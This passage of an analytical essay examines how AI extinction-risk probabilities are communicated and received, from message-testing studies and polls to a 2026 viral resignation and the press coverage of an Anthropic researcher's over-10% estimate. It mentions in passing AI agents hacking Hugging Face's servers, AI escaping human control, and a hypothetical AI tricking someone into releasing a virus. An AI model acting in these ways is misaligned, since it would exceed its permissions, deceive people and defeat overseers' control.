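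But a person can rate both extinction and misinformation a 9, while editors and lawmakers have limited space and time and must choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make readers care less about present harms. They did not test whether the warnings take up newspaper space and legislative time that would otherwise go to those harms.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The researchers, some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI risk, concluded that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public.

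That goes further than their data. One of the six themes would rank last even if all six persuaded people to act. The test had no control group without messages, and it did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the headlines did change beliefs about catastrophe.

The low ranking may have more to do with how abstract the messages were. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports on a project led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about an AI risk that featured either one victim or statistics about many. The stories about one victim increased concern more, and the most compelling was about a fictional victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. A story can therefore make a catastrophe vivid before it has happened, but readers can picture very little from a year like 2030 alone.

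### When the answer box changes the answer

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, also polled about 570 members of the American public in four rounds. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated it and answered the question again.

In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If these percentages are of all 500 people, 100 raised their probability and 75 lowered it, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In an earlier round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability while seven raised it.

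The answer format affected people's estimates more than most of the arguments did. Some people typed a number, some dragged a slider and others clicked a button for a range. Those who clicked buttons gave substantially lower probabilities, even before reading any arguments. One of the pollsters suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A poll that used sliders could therefore overstate how many people had changed their minds because of an argument.

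Researchers' AGI dates also depended heavily on the format of the question, even though the researchers knew the subject. Many members of the public know less about it and may have no settled probability of extinction. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their probability from 26% to 0%. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

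The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising probabilities. A reader of the results pointed out that the text cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, which probably explains why. Participants had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuring for most of them. A forecast of 2060 could likewise reassure people who had expected AI to take their jobs sooner.

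### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

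The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because people chose from ranges and the median could move only in whole steps. The estimated mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

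| Had heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because more of the information was new to them. The result for experts comes from two people out of ten and could easily be due to chance. Still, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings about AI risk did not significantly change the views of a larger group of AI specialists either.

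Everyone in the Harvard survey attended the talk, so there was no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their answers than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that answers rose, but it doesn't show why. People who had just spent an hour with the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and this would produce the same figure. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the remaining answers would misrepresent the audience.

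The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their starting median of about 50% was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 in response to a similar question that let them write in any number. The answer format may explain some of that gap. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, only one below 5% and three above 60%, and AI Impacts had found that the choice of answer buttons can affect responses.

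If the organizers had assigned seats by lottery and sent the same survey to the people who did not get one, the difference between the two groups would have shown how much the event changed people's answers. Asking both groups again a month later would have shown how much of the change lasted.

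## September 2026, when extinction odds reached the general public

Six months after the Harvard event on AI risk, a resignation brought the subject to millions of people who had not sought it out. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

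Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave one in reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, and that he thought the risk from present models was low. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

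Fortune wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* counted over 110 million views, and by September 13 the blogger paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million in *I Agree With Jacob*. One person can view a post several times, so the number of people reached was probably much lower. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Anthropic-chefen* that Hubinger's reply had over ten million views. Many people who heard the 10% figure must therefore have got it from a news report or someone else's post, often in altered form.

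The figure was not new or unusually high. Researchers had exchanged such estimates for years under the name p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the Canadian French-language newspaper L'Express, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Nobody knows why this post spread when earlier ones had not. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests that the reason was its timing, because AI agents had recently hacked the servers of the company Hugging Face, or perhaps Hubinger's exclamation mark.

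### The numbers in circulation

News reports soon put Hubinger's figure beside many others. The figures below come from Axios, Harford's column and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
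| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| 89 superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| 89 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI forecasters run by AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AI forecasters run by AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

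AIRO, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, is a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of "doom" at 99.99%. It notes that some people count only extinction as "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity losing control of society.

Estimates in such a list can cover different periods, so the largest is not always the most alarming. The nine forecasters' 30.5% covers 177 years. If the risk were the same in every decade, it would be about 2% per decade, a fifth of Hubinger's figure. The forecasters may well have expected most of the danger early on, but the published number does not show whether they did.

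Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction or extreme loss of human power had quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% in a December 2024 survey.

### From the chance of AGI to the chance of catastrophe

An AGI probability concerns whether a technology will exist. P(doom) also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2036, and thinks that if it does, there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then. Catastrophe by this route has a probability of

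0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

The total is slightly higher if AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. If the chance of that is 1% in the futures without AGI, it adds 0.4 × 1%, or 0.4 percentage points, and the total becomes 12.4%.

Leaving out "if AGI arrives" turns the 12% into 20%, which is two thirds too high. Leaving out "by 2036" keeps the number but makes it unclear whether the danger is expected within ten years or at any time in the future. The two deadlines also have to match. If the 20% covers catastrophes at any time after AGI, the 12% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and eventually causes a catastrophe, possibly decades later.

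The same p(doom) can come from opposite views. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance by 2036, and catastrophe an 80% chance if it arrives, also reaches 12%. She thinks AGI is unlikely by 2036 and would probably be disastrous, while the first forecaster thinks it is likely and would probably turn out all right. If new evidence about timelines made both 90% sure of AGI by 2036, and they changed nothing else, the first forecaster's p(doom) would rise to 18% and hers to 72%.

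People don't always keep track of the condition. In the Swedish survey described in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, 33.9% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected computers and robots to do all types of jobs as well as humans. If the first requires the second, at least one respondent in 20 contradicted themselves. However, some may have imagined a superintelligence that does certain jobs, such as plumbing, worse than humans. The result still suggests that a frightening outcome can seem more likely than one of the steps that would usually lead to it.

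### How the message changed

The Irish Times asked whether it was worth saving for a pension when there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone by the next World Cup, in 2030. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the risk before the World Cup would be only about 4%. The newspaper may have combined his probability with Coxon's "end of the decade". Paddo's summary also put Hubinger's 10% within "this decade".

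Other versions changed whose estimate it was. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented the estimate as Hubinger's own in the body but attributed it to Anthropic in the summary above the article. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, by contrast, explained that Anthropic had not adopted any such figure. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon, who had not given a number. Dagens PS's headline left out the deadline and called Hubinger "the Anthropic boss", which could be taken to mean Amodei.

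The most important omission was that Hubinger was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI began improving itself. A reader who knew only the 10% figure could reasonably think the danger was the chatbot on their phone.

Amodei's position shows how much a condition can add. He told CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that the probability of something bad was very low if companies built AI in the right way and very high if they built it in the wrong way. Suppose "very low" means 5%, "very high" means 65%, and the chance of building it the wrong way is one in three. The overall figure is then

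2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 65% = 25%

These three inputs are invented, but the result matches the 25% he had given Axios a year earlier. In this breakdown, nearly all of the danger comes from choices that companies and governments can still make. A reader who sees only the 25% might think the risk is fixed.

### Attention, alarm and opinion

Axios wrote that "an online panic erupted". The view counts show that the story attracted enormous attention, but people also look at posts out of curiosity, amusement or anger. The polls are better evidence of what the public thought, although several of their headlines were worse than Axios's claim.

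Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Common Dreams presented this result as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) presented it as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the questions The Blaze reports were about people's beliefs, and a person can believe there is a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

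The numbers also depend on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". It is easy to be at least somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still be deeply concerned about it because it would be so terrible.

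To find out whether opinion changed, pollsters need to have asked the same question before and after. The evidence of a sudden change is weak:

- Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.
- The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about as large as September's 1,277 people, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points.
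- YouGov (2023) found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race in April 2023, and YouGov found 43% that November. In September 2026 the figure was 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, but 44% among conservatives, who had been at 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The increase among liberals is large, but it could have happened at any time over three years. If the September news had caused most of it, conservatives would probably have moved too, and they did not. The news had reached most of the country, since 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

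Politicians reacted more visibly. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On September 15 he appeared at a Washington forum with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who rarely sides with Sanders. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and the episode gave him an occasion to do so again before a larger audience. Trump rejected a ban. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so a quick law was unlikely.

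The public mostly wanted something milder than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop its development completely. They worried more about people using AI to harm others, as did Quinnipiac's respondents, by 52% to 33%. Much of the September coverage, however, was about AI escaping control.

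Researchers disagreed over whether the warnings were well supported. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that making a virus requires the right order of steps, temperature and surroundings, and that an attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove with evidence. Hubinger had not explained how AI would kill everyone, so readers had no steps to check.

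Skeptics also suspected that the warnings were marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt. Dagens PS takes the suspicion seriously but notes that Hubinger admitted his own team had not found a solution, which marketing rarely does. Hubinger's motives don't determine whether 10% is a good estimate.

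### Do the odds inform people?

The best argument for publishing a probability is that the alternative, a word like "could", is vaguer. Coxon's "could kill us all" is compatible with a chance of 0.1% or 90%. Hubinger's ">10%" rules out any chance of 10% or less, so other people can disagree with it. If Hubinger and someone who put the chance at 0.1% both said only that AI "could" cause extinction, they would appear to agree.

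In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in autumn 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are vague intuitions presented as measurements. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate asteroid risk partly from physics. Estimates of extinction by AI have no similar past events or reliable theory behind them, so they rest only on personal judgment. People are used to probabilities based on data or a tested method, and they give these guesses the same respect.

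Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments basing policy on these forecasts. If officials restrict the release of AI models because of a forecast, they burden people who may reasonably reject it, and they owe those people an explanation. Saying that an expert felt the probability was about 10% explains little. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

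Some of the people who give these probabilities call them guesses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates them is "just making a wild guess", and he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she has written that the estimates vary widely because "we are clueless". But she suspects that the superforecasters' low figures are closer to the truth.

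That last judgment shows how hard it is to avoid probabilities. The case against false precision applies to 0.38% as much as to 10%, but a government that ignores both figures will still act as though the risk had some size. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international politics, accepts the numbers as long as everyone understands them as degrees of personal confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery. But Axios points out that people outside the labs hear 10% as a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for its next aircraft.

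A reader of Hanania's essay argues that the exact figure hardly matters, because a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for similar policies. This is plausible for precautions with few drawbacks, but less so for a long ban, which would also delay new medicines and might seem justified at 17% but not at 2%. Another reader warns that forecasters may give low odds because they expect governments to regulate AI. If so, the low odds are a poor argument against regulation, because they depend on it happening.

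AIRO partly addresses this problem. Its AI forecasters also make predictions about smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. Observers can check these forecasts within a few years and learn how well the forecasters judge AI accidents. As with AGI forecasts, a good short-term record would be only weak evidence that the extinction forecasts are accurate, but it would be better than no record.

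The decimal place in the nine forecasters' 30.5% is hard to defend. If the figure is an average, one forecaster changing an answer by nine points would move it by a full point. "About 30%, from nine people" would be more honest.

### How people read a displayed probability

Experiments with American election forecasts give some idea of how people respond to such numbers. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that showing people a candidate's chance of winning made them more certain of the result, and that many confused it with the share of the vote. A small lead can mean a high chance of winning. In a two-candidate race, an expected vote share of 52% with a standard error of two points gives the leader about an 84% chance. In a game in which voting cost participants money, lopsided odds also made them less willing to vote.

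The confusion probably extends to AGI countdowns, whose progress figures look like probabilities. Someone who hears of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone could also think that AI is expected to kill 10% of people. The effect on voting applies much less well to extinction odds. People skip an election when they think their side will win or lose without them, but a high p(doom) could make people either give up or call their senator. Election forecasters, unlike people who estimate p(doom), can also check their methods against many past elections.

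Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found a similar confusion in 2005 when they asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. The intended meaning is that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. In the four European cities, people more often thought that it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area. If a familiar forecast needs explaining, p(doom) surely does too, but it can't be explained by pointing to many similar cases, because it refers to an event that can happen only once.

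Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which assigns a numerical range to phrases such as "very likely". Readers tended to overestimate the small probabilities and underestimate the large ones. Printing the range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to what the panel intended. The same problem should affect AI warnings at least as strongly, since nobody has given "could" an official range. The study doesn't show which range would be right for AI.

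Forecasters might fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, using facts such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number only slightly, while saying in words that the number was uncertain reduced it more. But an unemployment range describes measurement error, whereas a p(doom) range of 1% to 25% describes how much researchers disagree, which readers may find less reassuring.

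These experiments were about elections, weather, climate and official statistics, so they are only indirect evidence about AGI countdowns. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to see a counter at 90%, a full probability curve or neither. They would then ask when people expected AGI and what they thought the 90% meant, and measure their anxiety again weeks later.

### Concern, scale scores and distress

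Poll answers, scores on psychological scales and patients' distress are different things, and patients' distress is much less common than the other two.

The most detailed scale, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has 21 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, gave it to 3,270 adults in January 2025. The sample matched the German population aged 18 to 74 by sex, age and federal state.

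| Part of the scale | Statements | Examples of what people fear |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI, reading its instructions |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking jobs or making people dependent |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, AI getting out of control |
| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike robots |

The average score was 69.6, or 3.3 per statement, slightly on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. Women, older people, retired people and those with less education scored higher on average.

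None of the scale's statements mentions extinction, a date or a probability, so it would mostly fail to measure the fear that spread in September 2026. Someone who gave the highest answer to all four statements on misuse and loss of control, and the lowest to everything else, would score 45, far below average, while someone terrified only of learning to use AI would score 69. This difference may partly explain why retired people, who have no job to lose, scored highly.

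People with higher scores also had more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of .34) and depression (.32). A correlation of .34 means that one measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Hajek and colleagues asked everything in a single survey, so they could not tell whether fear of AI makes people anxious or anxious people are more afraid of AI. An American study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that less lonely and less neurotic people had more favorable views of AI's effects on society, which is at least consistent with the second explanation. Most participants in that study disagreed that AI would take over the world.

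In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review published in August, Jo (2026) explains that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis and that there is limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. Jo treats it as a source of stress that can make existing problems worse. Clinicians should ask whether the fear is out of proportion to the threat and whether it disturbs the person's sleep, work or relationships. A person can report being very concerned in a poll without having any of these problems.

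Jo lists catastrophic fear about the future as one of five kinds of AI anxiety and suggests that media stories and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen it. That is plausible, but Jo's review does not show how much a published probability contributes to this fear.

Two therapists told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI, and one in Silicon Valley said such worries had become a regular part of her day, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Asharq Al-Awsat describes an Oregon workshop at which about half the therapists said clients had raised existential fears about AI. This is useful early evidence, but therapists see people already seeking help, and each workshop therapist who reported such fears may have heard them from only one client.

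Asharq Al-Awsat also describes a 32-year-old mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder who thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She had also just learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and her disorder makes her prone to escalating worry, so even in her case nobody can say how much the probability itself added to her serious distress.

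None of these polls, scales or clinical reports isolates that effect. Menon and Zhang's experiment randomly varied the date of a forecast, but it measured worry about jobs and gave no odds of extinction. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same warning and randomly assign them to see no number, "10%" alone, or "10%" with its deadline and condition. Measuring sleep and symptoms of anxiety over the following weeks would show whether any effect lasted.

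### Presenting the odds

Journalists and forecasters can already avoid the errors of September 2026. Here is Hubinger's estimate with its missing parts restored:

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic speaking for himself, puts the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at more than 10%. He worries about future AI that improves itself and thinks the risk from today's models is low. Other people's estimates run from below 1% to almost 100%, partly because they cover different events and deadlines. All of these estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has a tested method for making them.

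This takes four sentences instead of one. The climate experiment supports giving a number along with the words, and the rain study supports specifying the event. The experiments on official statistics suggest that including the range will reduce trust only slightly. The reason for including the deadline and the condition is arithmetical, since the number describes a different risk without them.

A headline that quotes a "10%" chance should include the forecast's deadline, even if nothing else fits. An article with more space should give the chance of AGI and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives separately, so that readers can see which one a forecaster has changed. It should also say what the forecaster assumes about regulation.

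Writers can also give the probability that extinction won't happen. If the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will still need their pensions, which answers The Irish Times' question for most savers. Writers should not present this as reassuring, because 10% would be an appalling risk if the estimate were right.

Clear wording may not make people less anxious, because someone who fully understands a 10% risk of extinction has good reason to be frightened. But editors can avoid adding to the distress by not presenting an old estimate as news. When a tenth article repeats Hubinger's figure, the risk has not gone up, and editors should tell readers it is the same number they saw last week. The therapists who spoke to CBS News advise anxious people to limit how much they read about AI and to notice when they are reading out of fear. Readers can follow that advice more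 easily when an article makes clear whether anything has changed.
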